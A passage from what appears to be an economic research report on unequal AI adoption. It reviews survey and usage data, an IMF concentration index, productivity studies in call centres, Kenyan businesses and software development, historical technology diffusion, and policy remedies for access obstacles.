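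The scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, so those predictions were a fairly good guide to what people did with Copilot in 2024. Computer, sales and office jobs scored highest. The correlation with wages was only 0.13, so wages explain less than 2% of the variation in the scores.

In Anthropic's results, by contrast, the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure earned 47% more than workers with none. One reason for the difference may be that programmers, who earn a lot, use Claude heavily. Another may be that Microsoft scores occupations by their work activities, many of which they share, so a question about a product can raise the score of shop assistants as well as market analysts. Neither study shows whether shop assistants use AI.

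People also find it hard to decide what work a conversation involves. Two people who labelled the same Copilot conversations had an agreement score of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score between the classifier and people was 0.40.

### What workers report

A survey can record a person's actual job. Bick, Blandin and Deming run a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, which the FRED Blog describes as nationally representative. They ask employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In the third quarter of 2024, 33.3% said yes, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the figure reached 45.2% in May 2026.

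That survey also estimates that workers used AI for 6.3% of their total working hours in May and saved time equal to 2.2% of that total. If AI users work the same hours as everyone else, a user with a 40-hour week spends about 5.6 hours working with AI and saves about two hours.

Gallup asks how often people use AI in their role. It samples randomly from a panel that it also recruits at random, which reduces the risk that people who like filling in online surveys distort the result. The first two rows of the table come from *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026), and the last comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (Gallup, 2026).

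| Share of US employees who use AI | Daily | A few times a week or more | A few times a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 13% | 28% | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 15% | 30% | 52% |
| August 2026 | 16% | 32% | 53% |

Daily use grew by almost a quarter in six months, while the share of employees who use AI at all grew by 6%. Much of the growth in daily use must therefore have come from people who already used AI occasionally. In August, 44% of technology workers used it daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the other industries.

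Only surveys can show how many people in each occupation use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) uses Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey to calculate this, along with the share of people doing each task who use AI for it. At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. At least half of the people who do a task use AI for it in fewer than 3% of tasks. The column calls this adoption shallow, which in this report's terms means a low adoption rate within each occupation. The figures don't show whether users choose strong or weak models.

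People who gain from AI at work may already have been better off. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports from another Gallup survey that employees who use AI are more likely to already hold good jobs. Among employees who used AI, 21% of leaders described its effect on their productivity as extremely positive, compared with 13% of individual contributors.

### Restrictions, training and gender in Denmark

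The most detailed evidence on why some workers don't use AI comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including teachers, journalists and software developers. They linked the 18,000 responses to government records, so they could compare people in the same workplace and see what users had earned before ChatGPT existed.

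Each year of age made a worker 0.7 percentage points less likely to have used ChatGPT for work, so a 50-year-old was about 14 points less likely to have used it than a 30-year-old. Users already earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT arrived, so researchers who simply compare the two groups' pay today could mistake this earlier gap for an effect of AI.

Within each occupation, the share of women who had tried ChatGPT in their jobs was on average 16 percentage points below the share of men. The gap remained among coworkers who did similar tasks, so differences in jobs can't explain it. GRIP's *ChatGPT use depends on employer restrictions and training, study finds* reports that women were about as optimistic as men about the tool's usefulness. Women were more likely to say they needed training, while men more often mentioned employers' restrictions and confidential data.

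In Humlum and Vestergaard's *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), an earlier version of the study, telling some workers what experts thought ChatGPT could do in their jobs changed their beliefs but had limited effect on whether they used it.

Employers seem to have more influence. In a later round of the Danish survey, encouragement and other support from employers raised chatbot adoption among workers from 47% to 83% and narrowed the gender gap. Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026) found a similar pattern among Danish employees more broadly. Two in three employees whose managers actively encouraged AI use used it every day, while three in five of those without such encouragement never used it. Managers probably encourage AI most in teams where it is useful, so these differences overstate what encouragement would achieve elsewhere.

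Occupational exposure scores alone would have predicted that women use AI more than men, the opposite of the actual gap. Anthropic found that women's share of the most exposed workers was 16 percentage points higher than their share of workers with no observed exposure.

The gender gap may also persist among people who already use AI. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, women's share of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was 6.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations. Women also handed over whole tasks less often and spent more time in chat. Claude Code uses the strongest models far more often than chat does, so women could catch up in adoption and still lag in depth of use. However, women made up only 12% of the survey's respondents, so those who answered may not be typical.

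So far, Danish data show little effect of chatbots on pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, followed 25,000 workers through records up to December 2024 and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Some chatbot users moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to change the average. The records end before agents became common, so larger effects may have appeared since.

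### The IMF concentration index

Most surveys cover a single rich country. To compare more than 100 countries, Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, built a concentration index for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from Claude conversations. It measures whether the hours that AI saves go mainly to well-paid or badly paid occupations:

index = (2 ÷ μ) × sum over occupations of g × (R − ½) × e

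Here g is the occupation's share of all hours saved, and e is its share of employment. R is the occupation's wage rank within the country, from 0 for the lowest-paid to 1 for the highest-paid, taken at the midpoint of the occupation's band. The scaling factor μ is the sum of g × e. A positive index means the savings go mostly to better-paid occupations.

Fan and Nguyen give an example with three occupations, each with a third of the workers:

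| Occupation | Share of workers (e) | Share of hours saved (g) | Wage position (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food service | 1/3 | 10% | 1/6 |
| Administration | 1/3 | 20% | 1/2 |
| Software | 1/3 | 70% | 5/6 |

Food service contributes −0.011 to the sum, administration nothing and software 0.078, for a total of 0.067. Since μ is 1/3, the index is 6 × 0.067 = 0.4.

The formula's index can move in the wrong direction when occupations differ in size. Suppose food service has 60% of the workers, administration 30% and software 10%, while the hours saved stay the same. Then 70% of the savings go to a tenth of the workers instead of a third, so the index should rise, but it falls to 0.36. This happens because the share g already depends on an occupation's employment, and the formula multiplies by employment again. The standard index, which counts employment once, would rise from 0.4 to 0.69.

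For the United States, the difference between Fan and Nguyen's index, 0.49, and the standard version, about 0.44, is small. Professionals there have 23% of the jobs and 84% of the hours saved. The error could matter more for countries where few people have professional jobs, such as India, with an index of 0.84, and Kenya, with 0.78. Their true concentration is probably higher than these figures suggest.

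Tanzania's index is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Fan and Nguyen conclude that professionals, who are fewer than 5% of Tanzanian workers, generate almost all of the gains there. Small samples may explain part of the high index. To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds tasks that appear too rarely in a country. This is the main reason 29% of conversations have no task at the country level, compared with 3% worldwide. Suppose a country has 300 conversations, 60 about changing software and 240 spread thinly over other tasks. If Anthropic withholds all the rare tasks, the country appears to use AI only for changing software. If the remaining conversations all fall in a top-paid group with 2% of workers, the index is 0.98.

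The index fell in 32 of 108 countries (30%) between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 (48%) between November 2025 and February 2026. About a third of countries had no change because all their conversations were in one occupational group, so the index fell in most of the countries where it could change. But more casual users joined Claude in the same period, and their personal questions also count towards occupations. The index could therefore fall without any low-paid worker starting to use AI at work.

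Richer countries have a lower index. In a regression on income alone, a country with twice the income per head has an index about 0.09 lower. Countries with a better IMF score for regulatory readiness, which rates how well their rules prepare them for AI, also have a lower index. Readiness and income are closely correlated, so their effects are hard to separate.

Neither predicts whether the index is falling, but having English as an official language does. Fan and Nguyen suggest this is because models were trained on more of those countries' laws, textbooks and business documents. The effect is tiny, about 0.004 per quarter, or less than a hundredth of the difference between Tanzania and the United States.

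### The $2.7 trillion estimate

Fan and Nguyen also estimated that the time AI saves is worth $2.7 trillion a year across 86 countries, or 3.4% of their combined GDP. They multiplied the number of conversations on each task by the hours saved per conversation and by the hourly wage in the relevant occupation.

Changing existing software, for example, accounts for 4.28% of conversations. If people have 800 million AI conversations a week across all products, 34.2 million of them are on this task. Claude estimates that a person would need 3.54 hours without AI and 0.30 hours with it, which saves 3.24 hours per conversation, or about 111 million hours a week. At the American wage of $50.89 an hour, that time is worth $5.64 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

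Fan and Nguyen estimate the figure of 800 million conversations by assuming that Claude has 200 million conversations a week and a quarter of the market. With 150 million conversations and a 35% share, they get a total of $1.6 trillion, and with 250 million and a 15% share, $6.1 trillion. These totals appear to be scaled from a central figure of $2.9 trillion, which the paper also gives. Scaled from $2.7 trillion, the range would be about $1.4 trillion to $5.6 trillion.

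The estimate also assumes that people use other chatbots for the same mix of tasks as Claude. This probably makes it too high, because AI saves the most time on software tasks, which are unusually common on Claude. Leaving out firms' use of the API pushes the estimate down.

A larger problem is that the calculation assigns a value to every conversation matched to a task, including homework and personal questions. Excluding the 54% of conversations that aren't for work would reduce the estimate to about $1.2 trillion, if those conversations save as much as the others.

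The American worker survey also suggests a lower figure than Fan and Nguyen's estimate of 4.2% of GDP for high-income countries. Workers reported saving 2.2% of their hours, which is worth about 1.3% of GDP if pay makes up about 60% of GDP. Better-paid people may save more time, but even if each hour saved were worth twice the average wage, the total would be 2.6% of GDP.

High-income countries account for 96% of the $2.7 trillion, partly because the method values time saved at local wages. An hour saved in Tanzania therefore counts for less than an hour saved in Norway, where wages are higher.

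### A farmer advised by a field officer

Suppose a field officer in Tanzania advises 200 maize farmers, none of whom uses AI. The officer asks Claude about a leaf disease and saves an hour of work, worth $3. On the next visits, the officer passes on the advice, and 20 farmers each save a sack of maize worth $30.

Fan and Nguyen's estimate would include the officer's $3 but not the farmers' $600. The conversation would probably count towards a professional occupation, so the concentration index would show the gain going to the top of the wage distribution, although farmers received nearly all of it.

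The index would be the same if the farmers had gained nothing. The officer might have used the spare hour to go home early, or Claude's advice might have been wrong and reduced the farmers' harvest.

The index might not change much even if all 200 farmers bought phones and asked Claude themselves. Diagnosing a crop disease is a task for agricultural scientists or advisers, so the classifier could still count their questions as professional work. A high index therefore shows that a country uses Claude mostly for professional kinds of work, but it is weak evidence that only professionals benefit. To find out whether farmers benefit too, researchers could give AI to field officers in some districts and compare the harvests with those in other districts.

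## Whether unequal use becomes a lasting capability gap

A field officer in Tanzania who has asked Claude about crop diseases for a year may ask better questions than a colleague who started last month. If the officers who start first usually work in richer districts, and they keep their lead, unequal use will have produced a lasting capability gap, and farmers in poorer districts will go on getting worse advice than farmers in richer ones.

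That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Using AI raises what people can get done.
2. The benefit grows with experience.
3. Early users keep their advantage when the tools change.
4. People, firms and countries that are behind do not catch up.

People who never use AI could fall behind even if experience with it made no difference. For those who start late, their lack of experience would explain why they remain behind once they have the same tools as everyone else.

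### Novices in a call centre

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents who got an AI assistant at different times, comparing those who already had it with those still waiting. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more customer issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and gave better help. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster and gave slightly worse help.

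One explanation is that novices learned the best agents' habits from the assistant, which would otherwise have taken them months. People who already worked that way had less to learn from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found signs that AI can even disrupt the work of top performers.

According to the evidence review in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), Noy and Zhang (2023) found that ChatGPT similarly narrowed the gap between workers in professional writing and raised productivity. The review also describes an experiment in which management consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than consultants without it.

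In the call centre and the writing experiment, the performance gap narrowed between people who all had AI. Suppose two novices each resolve 2 issues an hour and an expert resolves 3, and an assistant makes novices 30% faster but doesn't help the expert. If everyone has the assistant, the expert's lead over the novices shrinks from 1 issue to 0.4. If only one novice has it, that novice resolves 2.6 issues and the other still resolves 2, so a 30% gap opens between two people who were equal. Evidence that AI narrows gaps among its users therefore makes unequal access more worrying, because it suggests that novices lose the most by going without it.

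### Kenyan business owners

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI on less well-defined work. They used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 small business owners in Kenya, including owners of poultry farms and fast-food joints. A randomly chosen group got a GPT-4-based adviser they could message on WhatsApp as often as they liked. The others got standard business training guides. Only one owner in the whole trial mentioned these guides when describing changes to their business.

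On average, the adviser had no measurable effect on revenue and profit over the next two months, but the results differed with prior performance. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser made businesses that had been performing below the median before the trial do nearly 10% worse, and it may have made those above the median do more than 15% better. If an owner in the higher group earned three times as much as one in the lower group before the trial, and both had the typical result for their group, the ratio would rise to about 3.8 (3 × 1.15 ÷ 0.9).

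Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they followed different suggestions out of the nearly two dozen that the average owner received. Weaker performers tended to choose generic advice, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising, which can lose money if it doesn't suit the business. Stronger performers found more specific ideas, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

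Otis and colleagues planned to compare weaker and stronger businesses before they saw the results, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance. Their explanation for the difference is more tentative because they arrived at it afterwards from chat logs and survey answers.

AI seems to narrow gaps when it supplies the judgement and widen them when the user has to, which is probably why the results of the Kenyan trial and the call-centre study differ. A support agent can usually see within minutes whether a suggested reply solved the customer's problem, but a shop owner who follows advice to cut prices may not know for months whether it was a mistake.

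Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and might ask about a shop's costs before recommending a price cut. That could help weaker owners, as AI helped novices in the call centre, but the trial can't show whether it would. The trial also can't show how AI affects owners with little schooling, because the median participant was 26 and had a college degree.

### More code, but few more releases

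Two studies from 2026 measured what programmers produce with newer tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The measure was pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that colleagues review before it becomes part of the product.

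The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase, and pull requests became larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes the company later undid did not rise.

The extra work fell on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved them without comment. The company had unusually good conditions, including no limit on how much AI its developers could use, so He and colleagues consider its results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

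Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using AI with a similar one from a year earlier. The full set of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (recorded changes to code) by 180%. Developers worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the packaged versions meant for users. More new apps appeared in app stores, but total use of new apps did not increase.

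They attribute this to bottlenecks, meaning that people still have to review, test and launch what AI writes. They estimate that AI's output and human work are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that one can't replace the other at all. A simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights shows the effect:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

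If code rises to 2.8 times its earlier level and human work doesn't change, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise output by only 26%. If people also reviewed and tested 50% faster, the 2.8-fold rise in code would come with an 80% rise in output. Two firms with the same AI tools could therefore end up with very different output if only one of them reorganised its reviewing.

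A gap in AI use can also be much larger than the gap in finished work. The developers with AI made far more commits than those without it, but only modestly more releases. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity.

Less active developers gained more in relative terms but less in absolute terms. After adopting agents that work alongside them, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. These groups had started at about 0.4 and 20.7 commits a week, so the increases were roughly 0.9 and 13 commits. The ratio between the groups halved, from about 52 to 26, while the gap grew from 20 commits a week to 32.

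### Users of six months or more

The best-known evidence that the benefit grows with experience comes from Anthropic. In a February 2026 comparison, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation.

Long-standing users might have succeeded more often because they brought easier tasks, so Anthropic compared only conversations about the same narrow task. A long-standing user's request for a company valuation, for example, was compared only with newer users' requests for company valuations. This reduced the gap to about 3 points. When Anthropic also controlled for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country, the gap was 4 points.

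These controls can't remove differences between users. An accountant and a student may both ask for a company valuation, and the accountant will find it easier to explain what is needed. If accountants started using Claude earlier than students, they would look more successful because of their accounting training, even if they had learned nothing about using AI.

People who stop using Claude are a second problem, because they disappear from the data. Suppose 100 people sign up. Claude succeeds in 80% of conversations for half of them, whose work suits it, and in 60% for the other half, for an average of 70%. If half of the less successful group quit within six months and everyone else stays, the remaining 75 people average 73.3%. They would be 3.3 points ahead of a new group like the original 100, although nobody had improved. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and expects to get better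 at separating their effects from those of learning.

Anthropic also has Claude judge whether each conversation succeeded. Experienced users may be more likely to end a conversation in a way that looks successful, for example by asking for a final version instead of leaving after a good enough draft.

He et al. avoid some of these problems by comparing each developer's output with their own output before they used AI, so programmers who were always productive don't distort the comparison. They estimate that output reached 1.5 times its earlier level at the amount of use they observed, after removing changes that affected all developers in the same month. Developers still chose how much to use AI, and may have used it most in months when they had a lot of work to finish.

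The models also improved during that period, so gains from better models could be mistaken for learning. To check this, Demirer and colleagues examined developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Learning should have raised these developers' gains steadily, but the gains fell and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's strongest models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. GitHub's autocomplete tool ran on the same model throughout the months they studied in 2022, and its users' gains did not grow over time. Demirer and colleagues concluded that better models mattered more than practice.

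He and colleagues looked for similar jumps after three model releases and found no clear ones among AI users. The results may differ because one study covers a single company and the other covers public projects by developers of all kinds. Autocomplete may also be a poor test of learning, because there is little for users to learn. It is still unclear how much of the growth in output comes from experience.

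Even if people do learn from using AI, the gap will last only if early users keep improving. If people improved for six months and then stopped, someone who started two years late would be behind for two and a half years and then catch up. Anthropic's comparison divides people into only two groups, so it doesn't show whether early users keep improving. The level of schooling needed to understand users' prompts rises by almost a year for each year since they signed up, but this could also reflect who joined early.

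### Whether the lead survives new tools

Some skills become useless when the tools change. In 2023 many people learned to tell chatbots to think step by step, and reasoning models now do this by default. Someone who has never heard of the trick now gets the same benefit as someone who practised it for a year.

More general skills, such as dividing a job into parts and checking the result, probably carry over from one tool to another. At the company that He and colleagues studied, some developers used Cursor well before the 2025 goal, while most started using Claude Code after it. The company dropped Cursor in February 2026, and output per developer still came close to double in April. But He and colleagues count the first use of either tool as the start of AI use, so their results don't show whether experience with Cursor helped developers once they had to use another tool.

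Newer tools can help late starters overtake people who stay with old ones. Autocomplete raised developers' commits by about 36% after roughly half a year, while agents that work alongside the developer raised them by 109%. A developer who began with an agent in 2025 therefore probably gained more than one who had spent three years getting good at autocomplete and never switched. Most early users can also switch, and their lead then depends on how much of their skill carries over.

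AI can also teach people their own job. During outages of the call centre's assistant, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before they got it. This advantage doesn't depend on any particular tool, so it is more likely to last. An agent elsewhere who never had the assistant would learn the same things more slowly.

However, He et al. cite research suggesting that people who rely on AI for a long time can lose coding skills. Heavy users who lost these skills would have a lead only while they had access to AI. A country that lost access overnight, as Fable 5's users did in June 2026, could be worse off than if its programmers had kept practising without AI.

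The best call-centre agents may also contribute fewer ideas of their own for the AI to learn from. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a warning from the call-centre paper that top workers increasingly followed the AI's suggestions, although this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Later versions of the assistant would then have less to pass on to novices.

An organisation's other assets may give it a longer-lasting advantage than its staff's skill with AI. In the company that doubled its output, the gains were concentrated in code repositories created since 2022, and older ones hardly benefited. A bank that runs on software from the 1990s would have the same difficulty however well its programmers wrote prompts. Replacing that software could take years, though a future model might be able to work with it as it is.

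Similarly, large investments in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised work, trained people and let more of them make decisions. Firms that had made these changes kept the benefit when they bought newer computers.

### Two centuries of older technologies

Economists can use older technologies to study whether poorer countries catch up. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) used data on 25 technologies, from the spinning machines of the 18th century to the internet, in 139 countries. For each technology and country, they estimated the *adoption lag*, which is how long the technology took to arrive after its invention, and the *intensity of use*, which is how much the country used it in the long run compared with 17 Western countries, after allowing for income.

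The shape of a country's growth in use can show whether it adopted a technology late or uses it less intensively. Use of a new technology typically rises steeply and then more slowly, so a country still in the steep part probably adopted it recently. A country whose curve has the same shape as those of Western countries but stays below theirs uses the technology less intensively.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Average intensity compared with Western countries |
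|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 years | 30% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

The averages include the Western countries themselves, so intensity in the rest of the world was lower still. Adoption lags shrank everywhere, and faster outside the West, so technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones. But differences in intensity grew. The trend for non-Western countries is:

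intensity = e^(−0.60 − 0.005 × (year of invention − 1820))

By this formula, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 at about 55% of the Western level and one invented in 1980 at about 25%.

Between 1820 and 2000, average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 to 7.2 times that in other countries. Comin and Mestieri used their estimates in a model of economic growth and found that differences in the spread of technology could account for about three-quarters of the increase. Slow arrival of technologies mattered most in the 19th century, and low intensity of use in the 20th.

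AI seems to arrive quickly and then spread unevenly. ChatGPT reached most countries within a few years, while Claude use per person has recently become slightly more concentrated in the leading countries. If AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, the lasting differences will be in how much people use it, so counts of countries or people with access will understate the gap.

The historical trend is too weak to predict this, however. The year of invention explains only 11% of the variation in intensity among non-Western countries. Personal computers, mobile phones and the internet were also used less unequally than cars or tractors, although the countries with usable data differ between technologies. A chatbot has more in common with a mobile phone than with a tractor, since users don't need to import heavy machinery or build roads for it. Agents that do the most valuable work may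 need more, including computers, organised records and jobs that suit them.

### Faster diffusion and cheaper models

AI is also spreading faster than older technologies did, at least within one country. In January 2026 Anthropic modelled how Claude use in American states was moving towards the same level:

next quarter's use = (this quarter's use)^β

A usage index of 1 is the national average. If β is 1, differences between states never shrink, and the lower β is, the faster they shrink. Important technologies of the 20th century took around half a century to spread fully across the United States, which corresponds to a β of about 0.99. Anthropic estimated 0.77 for Claude. At that rate, a state with half the average use would reach 59% of the average after one quarter and 78% after a year. At 0.99, it would reach about 51% after a year. Convergence between states has since slowed, and Anthropic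 found none between countries.

Cheaper and open-weight models are the main reason to expect poorer countries to catch up. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and a country can download and use them without permission. Few earlier technologies were so easy to obtain in a nearly current version.

Poorer countries have sometimes skipped a stage of technology. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an IMF working paper, gives the example of M-Pesa, a Kenyan service that lets people send and save money by phone. It brought financial services to rural areas that had no bank branches, and other technology start-ups followed. The paper also mentions DeepSeek, which built an advanced model at relatively low cost with fewer powerful chips than its rivals reportedly needed.

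These examples mostly concern how quickly a technology arrives, which was already becoming more equal before AI. The widening gap that Comin and Mestieri found is in how intensively countries use a technology after it arrives. A free model file is of little use to a firm without computers to run it, and a low price per token doesn't help a clinic whose records are on paper. Cheaper models would narrow this gap only to the extent that price causes it. They are most likely to narrow it for people who already have a laptop and suitable work but can't afford a subscription, such as a freelance programmer in Lagos.

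Late starters who rely on open-weight models can catch up completely only in work that doesn't need the newest models, such as letters and homework.

### Income gaps in the IMF's model

Cerutti and colleagues estimated how much AI could widen income differences between countries over ten years. They first assumed how much AI would raise productivity in each region. Relative to the United States, their formula is:

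productivity gain = US gain × (preparedness ÷ US preparedness) × (exposure ÷ US exposure) × access

Preparedness is an IMF index that combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could strongly affect. Access is 1 if a region can freely get the necessary chips, data and technology, and less if it can't. The US scores 0.77 for preparedness and low-income countries score 0.35, so even with equal exposure and full access, low-income countries would get only 45% of the US productivity gain. The IMF's model of the world economy then takes these gains as inputs and adds effects on trade, investment and prices.

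The table shows the resulting increase in GDP after ten years, compared with a world without the AI gains and with full access everywhere.

| Region | Large AI gains | Small AI gains |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

AI raises GDP over ten years by 5.4% in America and 2.7% in low-income countries. If incomes per head follow GDP, the ratio between them grows by only 2.6% (1.054 ÷ 1.027). If the average American had 80 times the income of someone in a poor country, this would become 82 times. Between 1820 and 2000, the ratio between Western and other incomes grew by about 8% a decade on average.

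Cerutti and colleagues also tried a version that halves access for low-income countries and for emerging economies other than China. The American gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries, and the income ratio grows by about 4% in ten years. In a third version, poorer countries raise their preparedness to the level of the best country in their group. This reduces the differences, but most of them remain.

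The model can't test whether poorer countries will catch up, because it assumes that less prepared countries gain less. It estimates how much that assumption would matter. The main version also keeps preparedness fixed for ten years, so a country can't learn from using AI. The model leaves out inequality within countries and the difficulties of reorganising firms.

The size of the gains is even less certain. The model assumes that AI raises American productivity by between 1.5% and 4.3% over the decade. Acemoglu estimated 0.7%, while Aghion and Bunel's median estimate was 6.8%. These figures all predate the coding agents of 2026. If agents do much more of the work in rich countries than the IMF assumed, the gap could be several times larger.

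Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, using data on 56 economies and 16 industries. They expect AI to benefit advanced economies more in the short run because these economies have more knowledge-intensive industries and are better prepared. The study adds some support, but it also relies on preparedness and exposure, and it doesn't cover what happens once poorer countries have had time to adjust.

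### The case on each side

The strongest argument for a lasting gap is that AI mostly multiplies what people and organisations already have, whatever their skill with chatbots. In Kenya, owners with better businesses chose better advice. In the company that doubled its output, newer code gained far more than old code. Only firms with organised records and enough reviewers can turn extra drafts into finished work. These assets take years to build, and cheap models don't provide them. For two centuries, poorer countries have used new technologies less intensively even after getting them, so it would be surprising if AI were different without any effort to change this.

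The best argument against a lasting gap is that each new generation of tools takes less skill to use. Novices gained most in the call centre, and less active programmers gained most in relative terms on GitHub. Tools that people spent years learning lose their value when better ones arrive, so early users may be ahead only until the next release. Within a few months of the best model's release, late starters can get one almost as good for much less money. Heavy use has so far led to only modest increases in finished products, so heavy users may have a smaller lead than their token counts suggest.

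A lasting gap seems less likely among individuals who do similar work and can get the same tools, since there is little evidence that a year of practice with a chatbot gives them an advantage that a newcomer can't match. It seems more likely between firms or countries, because those that lag have disadvantages that go well beyond AI. For example, a ministry with paper files was already behind before ChatGPT, and AI gives ministries with digital files another way to get further ahead.

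### Data that would decide it

Most current figures on AI use cover different people at different times. To tell a lasting gap from a temporary one, researchers would need to follow the same people, firms and countries over time.

| What to measure | If the gap lasts | If the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| The same users' success on the same tasks over two years | Early users keep improving | Newcomers reach their level within months |
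| Users' output before and after a new tool arrives | Early users are still ahead | Late starters draw level |
| What people can do with AI switched off | Past users do better than people who never had it | No difference |
| Finished work per person in the same occupation in rich and poor countries | Differences grow as AI spreads | Differences shrink |

The most direct test would be a trial that varied when people got AI. Researchers could give an AI adviser to half of a group of Kenyan business owners now and to the rest in a year, then compare their earnings a year after that, when both halves had the same tool. If the early half still earned more, the delay would have had a lasting effect on earnings. The call centre also gave its assistant to some agents earlier than others, so researchers could already use its records to check whether the agents who started late caught up.

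## Using the data for access and diffusion policy

Governments are already expanding access without waiting for trials like these. Malta gives residents a year of ChatGPT Plus if they finish a short course, Estonia has put an AI tutor into every upper secondary school, and Malaysia has promised subscriptions to 100,000 young people. Whether such programmes help depends on what was keeping people from using AI. A free subscription won't help someone without electricity, and faster broadband won't help a firm in Singapore that can't use Claude because its owner is Chinese.

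### Matching the remedy to the obstacle

| Obstacle | Evidence that it exists | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A company's terms or a local law rules out the user | Change the terms or the law, or approve particular organisations |
| Price | People often reach the limits of free plans, and many upgrade when prices fall | Regional prices, subsidised subscriptions, API credit |
| Connectivity | Few people have electricity, internet or a computer | Power, cheaper data and devices, tools that work offline |
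| Language | Models score lower in the local language, and its speakers use AI less than others in the same occupation | More text and speech data, tests in the language |
| Skills | People with licences don't use them, or get worse results than others doing the same job | Training, encouragement from managers |
| Lack of suitable tasks | Few people have jobs with high exposure, but those who do use AI as much as their counterparts abroad | Tools for the work people actually do, digital records |

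A low adoption rate could come from any of these. Price looks like the obstacle in almost every poor country, because a $20 plan takes such a large share of income, but data on free plan use can help test this. If people who are online don't use a free chatbot, giving them a better one for free probably won't change much. If many of them reach the free plan's limits, price probably is the obstacle. The companies know how often that happens in each country but don't appear to publish it.

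Obstacles to using AI also compound each other. Suppose 40% of a country's adults are online, half of those speak a language that models handle well, half of those have work that AI could help with, and 40% of those can afford a paid plan. Then only 4% of adults could make good use of the plan. Making it free would raise this share to 10%, and so would connecting everyone, but doing both would raise it to 25%. In practice, connecting everyone would add less, because people who are offline are also less likely to have suitable work.

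Exposure scores give a rough benchmark for the last row of the table. Murugan and colleagues estimate that a country with an exposure score 0.10 higher has an AI User Share about 19 percentage points higher. A country far below the level predicted from its jobs probably has some other obstacle, such as price or language. A country that matches the prediction may have one too, because people in low-exposure countries also tend to face high prices and slow connections, and the prediction already reflects those obstacles.

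### Free subscriptions in Mozambique

Subsidised subscriptions would achieve little in Mozambique, even though price looks like a serious obstacle there. Average income is a little over $500 a year, and ChatGPT Plus costs $240 a year. Permission is not the main obstacle, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all support the country.

Only about a third of Mozambicans have electricity and about a fifth use the internet. Roughly half speak Portuguese, the official language, and AI models are weaker in most of the country's other languages. Murugan and colleagues put office and knowledge work at 5% of employment and agriculture at 73%.

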